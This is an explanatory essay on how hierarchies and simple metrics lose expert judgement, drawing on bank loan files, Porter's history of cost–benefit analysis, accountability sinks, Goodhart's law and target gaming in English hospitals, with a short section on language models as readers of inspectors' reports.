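*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) shows what loan officers knew and what their superiors did with that information, which the survey of banks' behaviour does not. It uses the credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, a loan officer collected hard information, such as audited profits and debts, and graded the firm from 1 to 7 on 18 more subjective questions, such as how professional its managers were. The application then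 went to one of five levels for approval, the lowest being the loan officer himself.

Before the officer did his research, the bank's manual fixed the approval level through complicated rules about the size of the loan, the firm's industry and other factors. Liberti and Mian could therefore compare firms that the same officer had assessed but that different levels had approved, while controlling for the characteristics that sent some firms to higher levels.

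Hard information counted for more, and the officer's grades for less, at the upper three levels than at the lower two. An audited score higher by one hundredth of a standard deviation added about 0.8% more to a firm's credit limit at the upper levels, while the same improvement in the officer's grades added about 0.7% less. The grades lost more weight on the more subjective questions, such as a firm's professionalism, than on questions an officer could answer partly from public data.

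The loan officer's grades lost weight abruptly between the second and third levels of approval. Approvers at the second level always worked in the same branch as the officer, while those at the fourth and fifth never did. At the third level, 17 firms had an approver in the same branch and 37 had one elsewhere, and the grades lost weight mainly for those 37. The grades also lost much less weight when the officer had been at the bank for at least seven years, but this difference disappears if officers are divided at the median of six years instead.

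Officers graded professionalism on a fixed numerical scale, and the bank had defined each point in writing. A 3 meant professional managers "at some key positions". Distant approvers still gave the grade less weight than colleagues who worked near the officer did. The number was easy to send, but it was not hard information, because a reader still needed to know which officer had given it.

Liberti and Mian doubt that officers were shading their grades as Crawford and Sobel describe. Officers wanted promotion, which gave them a reason to be accurate. Shading should also have shown up at the second level, where someone else already made the decision. Poor communication between people who don't know each other fits the evidence better. Stein's explanation would fit only if officers stayed motivated as long as the decision-maker was nearby.

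Giving less weight to soft information needn't make decisions worse. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels, although Argentina's economic crisis in 2001 makes those outcomes hard to interpret. Stronger evidence of harm comes from India, where a bank reorganisation changed the hierarchy in roughly 2,000 branches. Skrastins and Vig, in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, found that more hierarchy in a branch led to rationed credit, more standardised contracts and loans that performed worse. But hierarchical branches did better where corruption was common, presumably because a local officer's private judgement is of little use if he takes bribes.

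On this evidence, hierarchies tend to lose expert judgement, but much of the loss comes from distance and unfamiliarity between experts and their superiors. An education chief who has worked alongside his inspectors for years should learn much more from their reports than one who has never met them.

### Why data can travel

In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that the loss is part of what makes data useful, because people can combine data from many places only when someone has removed the context that made each observation different.

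His simplest example is his own marking. He gives every student essay both a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments he can judge an essay by what its writer was trying to do and draw on hours of class discussion. A student who wants to be a journalist gets advice on prose, and a nursing student gets advice on applying ethics to real cases. A dean who hadn't attended the class would find some of the comments puzzling, and nobody can average them. The grade can be sent to a law school or averaged with others, but it contains none of the detail in the comments.

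The "hide", an old measure of land, was the amount needed to support an average family. To measure one, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and how a drought would affect them all. Acres are much less informative about whether a family will eat, but someone with no local knowledge can measure them. Nguyen writes that societies tended to switch from hides to acres as they moved from local government to large central bureaucracies.

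Categories also leave out whatever their designers didn't think worth recording. Nguyen takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied the international classification that health officials use for causes of death. It has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the natural world it has only cliffs and "other", so falls from a haystack and from a tree both count as "other".

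Nguyen argues from examples, and it would be too strong to conclude that all shared data must be crude. He accepts that specialists can rely on each other's training, so data that forensic doctors collect for other forensic doctors can keep more detail. Data for a wider readership has to lose more context, and data for the public has to lose the most. This fits well with the Argentine bank, where a subjective grade stayed useful among colleagues in the same branch. Nguyen also grants that trusting local experts can allow corruption, as Skrastins and Vig's results would suggest.

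Many organisations try to keep some context by adding a space for comments. Nguyen's university has one in its grading system, but the system adds up only the grades, so very little from the comments reaches senior administrators.

### Language models as readers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could change this because they can read the comments. An education office could give a model the inspectors' reports on all four hundred of its schools and ask which are struggling and why, so the chief's lack of time would matter much less.

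Technology has shifted the boundary between hard and soft information before. Stein cites research by Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan, who found that the average distance between small American firms and their banks grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s. They took this as a sign that banks had more hard information. Stein points to credit scoring as one way to turn information about small firms into hard information.

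According to a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, language models can help bureaucracies bring together knowledge they have but can't find. Papers in a Nebraska field office, for example, might turn out to matter once someone combines them with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Models are also good at translating between the jargons of different departments, which is such a problem in the American armed services that the Defense Department runs a programme to agree on terms. The essay also cautions that departments sometimes use different words because they do things differently, and a smooth translation can hide that.

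The essay's main concern is rare cases. Training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in unusual situations, and the model may give no sign that a situation is unusual. The essay cites Daniel Berliner, who argued in *Boston Review* in 2024 that language models are good at sorting public comments into broad themes but poor at spotting the rare, unexpected comment that officials could learn most from. In the education office, that comment might be the one report that mentions children arriving hungry since a local factory closed.

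Berliner was writing about the models of 2024, and a current model told to look for odd reports would probably find many of them. A more lasting problem is that the chief can't easily tell what the model has left out. He can get some idea by reading a few dozen reports himself and comparing them with the summary, but only if he knows what a good report contains. Berliner also warns that a model's answer can depend on the exact wording of the question, so an official with an agenda could word it to get the answer he wants. These arguments are based on how the models work and on earlier research, not on a trial in which officials used a model to read their staff's reports, which would be more informative.

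A model that reads faster can still read only what the inspector wrote down. She may look harder and write more if she expects the chief to act on the model's summaries, but she has no new reason to do so if she expects him to keep allocating money by test scores. The model also can't confirm her impression that a head teacher is honest, so that information is still soft.

Her bias remains too. A model might estimate it by comparing her old reports with how the schools later did, but that alone wouldn't restore her finer distinctions. In Crawford and Sobel's analysis, they are lost even though the chief knows the bias exactly. This would change if a machine with no incentive to inflate the grants did the inspecting. *Truthful AI Advisors* uses the Crawford–Sobel limit as a benchmark for language models that give advice. An AI adviser whose messages distinguish many more levels than the limit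 allows is revealing more than a self-interested adviser credibly could.

Liberti and Mian found that distant readers didn't know how to interpret an officer's grades, and this is the problem for which models seem most promising. A model given everything an inspector wrote over ten years might detect that her "satisfactory" is high praise. It could then give a chief who has never met her some of what a colleague in the next office would know.

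Much of this benefit disappears if the office asks the model only for a score, as AI developers often do when they have one model grade another's answers. Suppose two schools both get 62. One has lost its maths teachers, and the other has good teachers but a serious bullying problem. The chief can't tell from the scores that only the first needs to recruit, however carefully the model read the reports. A more accurate score wouldn't help, because 62 may be right for both.

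The office can avoid some of this by keeping the inspectors' full reports. A form with fixed categories limits what the office can look up later, but a model can search the full text for things nobody had thought of when the reports were written. If maths results fall across the city, the chief can ask which schools had trouble finding maths teachers two years earlier. This only works if he thinks to ask and an inspector mentioned the problem.

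## Why distrust and fear of blame favour simple measures

A city education chief who has read and understood every inspector's report may still decide by test scores. If he closes a school because its average score has been below 40 for three years, angry parents can check the figure. If he closes it because an inspector he trusts found the teaching lifeless, they have only his word and hers, and they may suspect that he wants to sell the building.

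The scores protect the chief from people who don't trust him and from blame if the decision turns out badly, however poorly they measure teaching. This helps explain why those in charge find simple measures safer, which Pournelle's law alone does not. But the same pressures affect a chief who cares only about the children, and the parents' suspicions are sometimes correct.

### The Army engineers and their ratio

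Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions often move from judgement to calculation because they are politically weak, rather than because their knowledge has improved. He told Adam Florin in *the greatest number*, an interview that began in 2017, that many accountants and engineers would have preferred to use their expertise flexibly and make exceptions where necessary. They accepted rigid rules because sceptical outsiders were criticising them and they lacked the standing to resist.

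Stronger professions kept their discretion. Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), describes how Victorian accountants and actuaries fended off the British government's attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts. It also cites high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on their personal assessments of one another.

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of America's levees and harbours. For over a century, according to Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance*, the Corps chose projects by weighing many considerations, mostly in words. Members of Congress kept accusing it of favouring projects in particular politicians' districts. Congress couldn't check the engineers' judgement, so the engineers defended themselves with cost–benefit analysis, which adds up a project's expected benefits and costs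 in money.

The National Research Council's *New Directions in Water Resources Planning for the U.S. Army Corps* (1999) traces the idea back to 1808, when Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin called for an analysis of the benefits and costs of proposed waterways. But according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so there was little need for standard methods.

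In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress required that the benefits of federal flood projects, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed the costs. A dam could pass this test even if it enriched one valley and ruined another, as long as the winners gained enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually did.

Around 1940, electricity companies and railways began to attack the Corps's numbers. But the Corps had its worst disputes with other government agencies, especially the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation projects in the West. Each agency calculated benefits in a way that suited its own work. Suppose a dam would cost $10 million, prevent $8 million of flood damage and add $3 million to local farmers' incomes. An agency that counts both benefits gets a ratio of 1.1 and recommends the dam. An agency that leaves out the farmers' gains,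 because it thinks the new crops will only replace crops from elsewhere, gets 0.8 and rejects it.

The agencies tried to agree on common methods. In 1950 a subcommittee of their joint river basin committee produced a manual known as the Green Book, but the committee never officially adopted it. On 31 December 1952, shortly before he left office, President Truman imposed stricter standards in Circular A-47. Every purpose of a project now had to be worth its cost, so gains from flood control could no longer make up for losses on irrigation. Congress routinely got round the directive, and the Corps made little use of it in the 1950s. As negotiation failed, the agencies turned to economic theory to defend their methods. Engineers had been practising cost–benefit analysis before economists took it up, as Porter (2007) notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*.

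This history supports Porter's claim that outside pressure produced the rules. It gives less support to the idea that Congress simply wanted an unbiased figure from experts it distrusted. Members wanted protection against favouritism towards other members' districts, but they were much less keen on a test that might stop their own projects.

Anyone can see that a ratio of 1.1 is more than 1, but to calculate the ratio, someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, and a distrustful reader can dispute every such decision. In the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, cost–benefit analysis added to a long fight over flood control instead of ending it, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

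Once established, the ratio was hard to replace. The guidelines of 1983 concentrated on benefits to the national economy. Slides from the National Academies summarise the White House budget office's attitude as "Higher NED Numbers Win", where NED stands for national economic development. Congress asked for broader guidelines in 2007, but intervened when the administration's 2014 revision would have applied to the Corps. In 2020 it told the Corps to broaden its approach. EDF (2023), an environmental group, reported that funding still depended heavily on a project's net economic benefit. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) issued its new procedures in December 2024, seventeen years after Congress first asked for broader guidelines.

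### Choosing a metric can get someone fired

Many companies also rely on crude numbers, even though they don't have to satisfy Congress. The technology writer Ivan Vendrov asks why in *Metrics, Cowardice, and Mistrust*. He thinks companies that maximise simple engagement figures, such as how many people use an app each day, often aren't serving their own financial interests. He doesn't think the difficulty of measurement is enough to explain why they do it.

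His first explanation is cowardice, which he also calls risk-aversion. A product manager who decides whether to keep a new feature by trying to understand what it does to its users is making a judgement, and she can lose her job over it. If she instead runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions, and keeps the version with higher engagement, nobody can blame her for the choice.

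His second explanation is mistrust. The company could let someone with good judgement decide, but whoever chose that person would be answerable for the choice. The chief executive doesn't trust the head of product, and the board doesn't trust the chief executive, so everyone asks for numbers.

A richer metric could combine, say, users' satisfaction, how much they learn and whether they regret the time they spent in countless ways. Someone still has to choose the measures and their weights, and that person can be blamed for choosing badly. The number of daily users is a familiar default, so no one in particular has to defend it.

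*TBM 296*, a post from a newsletter about software teams, describes a company whose senior leaders were under pressure to find an objective metric and didn't trust their engineers much. The leaders settled on counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and the engineers were soon openly discussing how to game the count. The post defends the leaders, saying they took the least bad option they could agree on.

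Fear of blame can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the education chief makes the wrong decision about a struggling school 20% of the time if he follows his inspectors and 30% of the time if he follows the test scores. A mistake based on the scores brings him one bad week in the newspapers, but one based on an inspector's opinion looks like his own fault and brings the equivalent of five. On average, he suffers 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 bad weeks per decision with the scores and 0.2 × 5 = 1 with the inspectors. The scores are much safer for him, although they lead to 50% more mistakes.

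Now suppose he also cares about the children, so that every mistake makes things worse for him by a further h, whether or not he followed the inspectors. He will follow them if 0.2(5 + h) is less than 0.3(1 + h), which requires h to be more than 7. So a chief will take the risk if he is devoted enough to the children, but not if he thinks mainly of his position. This is probably the best case for connecting the Iron Law to simple measures, because here the chief's motives affect which metric he picks.

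But it takes a lot of devotion to pass 7, and there is an easier way to change his mind. If a mistake based on an inspector's opinion brought him less than 1.5 bad weeks, he would follow the inspectors even if he didn't care about the children at all. His choice depends on how much worse people treat him for an honest error of judgement than for an error he made by following the rules.

### Accountability sinks

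The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a formal process replaces someone's judgement, so nobody is responsible for the result. Martin Sustrik, a software engineer, popularised the idea in his essay *Accountability Sinks*, where he argues that a bureaucratic process is ultimately "about responsibility and the ways to avoid it".

In one of his examples, which he takes from Davies, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's airport in April 1999 without import papers. Staff of the airline KLM put them all into an industrial shredder, on the orders of a government department. KLM's management later called the order unethical but said its employees had acted correctly in a formal sense. In another, a credit company's cards had room for only 24 characters, so it rejected every applicant with a longer name, and those applicants never learned why.

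A metric can have the same effect. If the education office closes every school that scores below 40, the official who signs a school's closure letter is applying a threshold that someone else chose without considering that school. Parents who think their school is an exception have nobody to persuade. Davies notes in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that scholars had studied similar problems before he named them, in books such as Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game*.

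Sustrik doesn't think people should always be answerable for their decisions. Academic tenure lets scientists pursue unpromising ideas because nobody can easily dismiss them for failing. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on a runway where another plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisors what she thought had happened, and nobody punished her. Sustrik argues that her honesty helped investigators look at the tower's equipment and procedures, and that punishing her would have made other controllers less willing to take responsibility.

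One reader replied that several of Sustrik's favourable examples are not accountability sinks, because they show people taking responsibility. This seems right. The controller still had to explain what she did, but she didn't have to fear losing her job for explaining it. The education chief would need similar protection before he could safely admit that he had trusted his inspector and that they had both been wrong.

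### What experts do when outsiders are watching

Distrust can also change the experts' own work. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that demands for openness encourage deception. People who know the public will read everything they write may massage the truth or write bland reports that offend nobody. On this view, a doctor still treats the patient as she thinks best, then writes whatever reason the official form requires.

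Nguyen agrees with O'Neill but thinks the damage can go further, because experts who have to justify themselves to outsiders may stop doing things they can't justify in outsiders' terms. He starts from the fact that many expert reasons are inaccessible to other people. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, partly from its colour and movements, even if she can't spell out a rule. If she is allowed to act only on reasons a layperson could check, she has to work more like a beginner.

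Nguyen sets out degrees of this effect, which his example of the National Endowment for the Arts, the American government's arts funder, makes easier to follow. In the agency's early years, members of Congress suspected it of favouritism and complained that the plays it funded did badly at the box office. He describes several ways in which experts might respond to such pressure:

- They fund the plays they think best and invent commercial reasons for the choice. This is O'Neill's worry.
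- They rule out plays that would sell too few tickets, but choose among the rest on artistic merit.
- They pursue ticket sales because money or promotion depends on them, while still giving some weight to merit.
- They come to think of ticket sales as what good theatre is.

The first response is harder when outsiders can check the figures. Box-office receipts were public, so the agency could hardly pretend that an unpopular play had sold well.

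O'Neill and Nguyen therefore disagree about what better auditing would achieve. If the deception O'Neill describes were the whole problem, an auditor who caught every invented reason would make the experts honest. On Nguyen's account, the same auditor might only lead them to abandon good decisions they can't explain, instead of inventing reasons for them.

The best evidence he cites for the last response comes from American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal. This shows that a public number can change what professionals aim for, but the rankings also affected the schools' finances, so it is hard to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of money.

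Nguyen thinks checking experts' results is less intrusive than checking their reasoning, because it lets them choose their own methods. This works well for bridges, since anyone can see whether one has collapsed. It works less well for a philosophy course meant to make students more curious or intellectually humble, because recognising success takes some skill. Universities under pressure from state legislators have tended to report graduation rates and graduates' salaries instead.

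A philosophy department could send its students' essays to philosophers elsewhere, who would know what to look for. Nguyen prefers this kind of oversight by fellow experts, but it won't reassure a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless. Putting expert regulators in charge has the same weakness, because the public must then decide whether to trust the regulators.

### When the experts are the problem

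Nguyen accepts that openness exposes corruption and incompetence, and that the public sometimes needs it badly. Two cases in Ravetz's review should worry anyone who would rather leave experts alone. The Victorian insurance business had already suffered serious scandals when its accountants and actuaries asked the government to rely on their judgement. They argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, but a failing insurer would also have wanted people to believe that. Ravetz blamed Britain's "mad cow" epidemic, a century later, largely on government complacency, including the failure to set up a database of affected cattle and herds. He saw this as a weakness of Britain's closed, informal style of regulation.

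Heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England is an even harder case for defenders of private expertise. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, became worried about how many babies were dying after operations. He collected figures and raised the matter with colleagues, but the operations continued. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol than would have died at a typical unit.

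No parent could have judged the surgeons' technique. A count of deaths is a crude measure, because some hospitals treat sicker babies, but it was good enough to show that something might be badly wrong. The case also suggests that experts need some distance from the peers they oversee. Bolsin's colleagues knew enough to interpret his figures, but they also had to keep working with the surgeons.

Bristol shows how much Nguyen's argument depends on the experts being reasonably good and honest. It doesn't refute him, since a baby's survival is much closer to a bridge that stays up than to a student's curiosity. He says himself that surveillance is most justified where the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people watching them are careful. But outsiders often can't tell a corrupt expert from one with subtle reasons, so they can't tell which situation they are in.

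Experts also sometimes lack part of the expertise a decision requires. Nguyen's example is COMPAS, software used in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had to decide whether to use information about defendants' social and economic circumstances, which makes the predictions more accurate but may lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Knowing how to build such software doesn't make anyone an authority on fairness, so outsiders have a stronger claim to see how the developers decided.

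### What simple measures are good for

Vendrov has some sympathy for crude metrics, because they can be hard to fake. His example is the homicide clearance rate, roughly the share of murders that the police solve. It doesn't capture everything the police should do, but murders are conspicuous and the numbers are hard to fudge. He expects that judging the police by an elaborate index designed by a committee would produce worse results overall.

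The example is weaker than it looks. Baughman (2020), a legal study of police effectiveness, defines the clearance rate as the proportion of reported crimes for which the police arrest someone and refer them for prosecution, and calls such rates "highly manipulable". That criticism covers all kinds of crime, and murder is surely one of the harder ones to hide. But only the number of murders is hard to fake, not the proportion cleared. The police decide whom to arrest, and an arrest can clear a case even if they arrest the wrong person.

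The murder count itself would be harder for the police to influence, though it depends on much besides policing. The law review article *Social Trust in Criminal Justice* instead proposes judging the whole justice system by how much people trust it. Trust is closer to what a city wants from its police, but someone would have to decide how to measure it, which would again require Vendrov's committee.

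Simple measures also limit favouritism. Porter told Florin that strict rules enforce "a kind of equality", because nobody can get special treatment. He cautioned against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who is needy. Even without ill will, such officials may respond most to suffering among people near them. The system is especially bad for people whom others see as different. A fixed income limit turns away some families who need help, but it treats families with the same income alike.

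A reader of Sustrik's essay said he would rather appear before the worst American judge than the best North Korean one, because the American judge has to follow rules and he could appeal the ruling. Rules that let officials avoid responsibility can also stop powerful officials from doing as they like. A published threshold for closing schools, for example, at least makes it harder for the chief to spare the school his own children attend.

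These are good reasons to use a simple measure when the people in charge may be dishonest or prejudiced, but they don't make it a better measure of teaching. A city that can trust its inspectors loses more by relying on scores than one that can't.

### When people can rely on a judgement

The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) that trust can rest on self-interest rather than good character, provided that an employer who broke a promise would lose enough future cooperation.

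In their model, an employer and a worker can both see how much the worker has contributed, but no court could verify it. A court could verify a separate objective measure, but it reflects her contribution imperfectly. The employer can sign a contract that ties her pay to the objective measure, but he can only promise a bonus for her actual contribution. Once she has done the work, he is tempted to call it poor and keep the money. If he does, she will never believe such a promise again.

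He keeps his word if the bonus, b, is no larger than (V − F)/r, where V is what the relationship earns him each year while she trusts him, F is the most he could earn each year without trust, and r is the interest rate. Dividing by r converts the yearly loss, V − F, into a single sum.

Suppose the education office promises a teacher a £5,000 bonus if her lessons improve. The arrangement is worth £2,000 a year to the office after it has paid her, but would be worth nothing without her trust. Breaking the promise would save the office £5,000 now but cost it £2,000 a year for ever, which is equivalent to £20,000 today at an interest rate of 10%, so the office pays the bonus.

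Now suppose the city introduces a fairly good test, and rewarding teachers by test scores alone would be worth £1,600 a year to the office. If the office breaks its promise, it loses only £400 a year, or £4,000 in all, which is less than the bonus. The teacher can work this out, so she ignores the promise, and the office has to settle for the test. A simple measure can therefore displace a better judgement just by being a decent substitute.

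A mediocre measure can have the opposite effect. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found cases in which neither the objective measure nor the employer's judgement would work alone but the two would work together. If the office ties part of the teacher's reward to test scores, she has to take less of the reward on trust, and the office has less to gain by cheating her.

How long a chief will stay also matters. A chief who will leave in two years, and doesn't care what happens after that, would lose only about £3,500 by breaking the £5,000 promise, even if there were no test to fall back on. If an office moves its chiefs around quickly, its staff will therefore probably demand fixed criteria, even if each chief is honest.

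The model optimistically assumes that both sides agree about what the worker achieved. In a real school, the chief may sincerely think the lessons were dull while the teacher thinks they were her best yet, and she can't easily tell whether the chief is being strict or dishonest. The parents of a closed school are in an even weaker position. They may deal with the chief only once, so they have no future cooperation to withdraw, and they can reasonably ask for a number they can check.

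## What happens when rewards depend on the measure

Suppose the city education office judges its schools by test scores, which gives parents the number they asked for, and ties teachers' pay and jobs to those scores.

Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will then stop tracking good teaching. Economic theory supports a weaker prediction, that the damage depends on how large the rewards are and what the measure leaves out. English hospitals are a good test because the government put heavy pressure on them to cut waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals and ambulance services manipulated their figures, but one of the crudest targets appears to have saved lives.

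### Effort moves to what pays

Economists had mostly modelled workers with a single task, so in their models a bonus could only make people work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks, some of which the employer can measure only badly or not at all. A bonus then also changes how she divides her time among them. Their main example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

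In a simple version of the model, the worker's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage, x is a noisy measure of her work on one task and α is the bonus for each unit of x. She finds an hour on one task as tiring as an hour on another. The best α is the one that maximises

B − C − ½rα²σ²

where B is the value of everything she does, C is what the effort costs her, r is how much she dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise in x. The last term is there because a noisy bonus makes her pay partly a matter of luck, and the employer has to pay her extra to put up with that.

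Even without noise, the bonus can reduce B. Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and spends m hours on work the test measures and u hours on work it doesn't. The value of her teaching is √(m × u), so neither kind of work is worth anything without the other. An even split gives √(20 × 20) = 20, while 30 hours of tested work and 10 of untested work give about 17. If the office pays even a tiny bonus for tested work, and she cares only about money, she spends all 40 hours on it. The value of her teaching falls from 20 to zero, but the office sees only m, so it thinks her work has doubled.

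Most teachers presumably care about what their pupils learn. Suppose each unit of value matters as much to this teacher as £100 of pay. She then gives up some value for the bonus, but not all of it:

| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| £10 | 22 | 18 | 19.9 |
| £58 | 30 | 10 | 17.3 |
| £133 | 36 | 4 | 12 |

The smallest bonus does almost no harm, while the largest destroys 40% of the value. A teacher who cared less about her pupils would shift more of her time for the same money. So if Pournelle is right that devoted teachers lose out, any given bonus will do schools more harm.

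A bonus may also persuade the teacher to work longer. But if she works 50 hours and spends 40 of them on tested work, the value is √(40 × 10) = 20, the same as she achieved in 40 hours without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying a fixed wage can be best for an employer, even when the employer can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Their result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the weaker the bonus should be on the task the employer can measure. They think this helps explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary.

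If the tasks can be separated, the employer can also assign them to different people. One teacher could spend 40 hours on basic skills and earn a bonus, while another spends 40 hours on discussion and essays for a fixed salary. Together they would produce √(40 × 40) = 40, as much as two teachers who each split their time evenly. Separating the tasks works less well if pupils learn to reason partly by doing arithmetic.

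Employers can also restrict what else people do at work. A salesperson on commission already has a reason to sell, so her employer can let her run a few errands during the day. A salaried official has no commission to motivate her, so Holmstrom and Milgrom expect her employer to set stricter rules.

The flat pay and many rules that people dislike in government offices may be a sensible way to run an organisation whose goals are hard to measure. The trouble starts when someone adds a large reward for the part that is easy to measure. This is a difficulty for the claim that bureaucracies fall back on simple measures.

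### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure can mislead even if nobody changes how they work. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways pursuing a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

The regressional variant comes from noise. A school's score, M, equals its true quality, G, plus luck, such as an easy paper or a flu outbreak on the day of the test. When the office picks out the schools with the highest scores, it picks good schools but also lucky ones. If quality and luck both follow bell curves, are independent, and luck averages zero, the best estimate of a school's quality is

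E[G | M] = μ + (σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_N²)) × (M − μ)

where μ is the average score, σ_G² is the variance of true quality and σ_N² is the variance of luck. Suppose the average is 50 and both standard deviations are 10. The fraction is then one half, so a school that scores 70 has an expected quality of only 60.

No one has cheated or even tried to raise a score. The next year, the school will probably score about 60, and the office may wrongly accuse it of complacency. A school that scored 30 will probably rise to about 40, even if the office only sent it a stern letter. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. It also applies to inspectors, who have good and bad days too. But the office can reduce the effect by averaging four years of scores, which would halve the standard deviation of the luck. A school averaging 70 would then have an expected quality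 of 66.

In the extremal variant, the measure works well in the usual range but fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Similarly, test scores between 40 and 60 might track good teaching quite well, but perhaps a school can reach 98 only by drilling its pupils all day.

The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Suppose an education office notices that good schools tend to have large libraries, so it buys books for the other schools. The office can then no longer identify good schools by library size, and the teaching may be no better.

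The adversarial variant requires other people with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The teacher who shifts her hours towards the test is a milder case because she breaks no rules.

These problems need different solutions. Catching cheats does nothing about lucky schools, and averaging more years of data won't stop anyone breeding cobras.

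### When the number becomes the aim

Easy metrics tend to displace vague goals, as Manheim argued in his Ribbonfarm essay. A teacher who has to justify her work can point to her pupils' scores, but the goal of "a good education" gives her little guidance on what to do each day.

Manheim's answer, from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, is a mission that staff understand well enough to do what their chief would do in their place. Wilson asked whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. A mission should help most where managers can see neither, but vague goals also make the mission hard to explain.

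People can also come to want the number for its own sake. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how someone whose values are subtle or still forming can adopt a simplified version from outside without tailoring it to their own life. Two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives, on holiday in Europe, refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners because these didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits.

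Nguyen distinguishes this from responding to an incentive. The law schools that chased magazine rankings had donations and applicants to protect. Many prospective students, by contrast, seemed to assume that the best school for them was the highest-ranked one they could get into.

A person can use a simple number as a guide without value capture if she remains in control of it. She might aim for a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether she feels healthier, and choose a different goal if she doesn't. Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, "application capture", in which people state their values as they always did but apply them through the metric. An education chief might sincerely say that children's curiosity comes first, then judge schools only by their test scores.

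In the multitask model, the teacher goes back to splitting effort evenly as soon as the office abolishes the bonus, but a teacher who now believes good teaching means high scores would keep drilling.

Nguyen's best evidence that this can happen without rewards is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned that the ranking was a gross simplification, but governments mostly ignored the warning and worked to improve their positions, even though no concrete reward depended on their rank. A high ranking is good publicity, however, so it is hard to tell whether a government had changed its values or just wanted to look good.

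### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the Department of Health in England published annual star ratings for public health care organisations. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such system, so they are a useful comparison.

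The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

The pressure made a large difference to ambulance services. Their target since 1996 had been to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. By the end of the first year in which the target counted heavily towards their star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

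Some of these figures were false. A health inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls normally falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests staff had lowered slightly longer times. The services also classified calls inconsistently. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the life-threatening category and others more than 50%.

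Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

In the worst case, one hospital met its target for seeing new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. This is an example of the multitask model, with new appointments as the measured work and follow-ups as the unmeasured work.

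In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. The true extent is unknown because nobody audited the data systematically, and ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look. In 2004–05, official figures put the share of emergency patients seen within four hours at 96%, but in a survey of patients it was only 77%. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but a 19-point gap is large.

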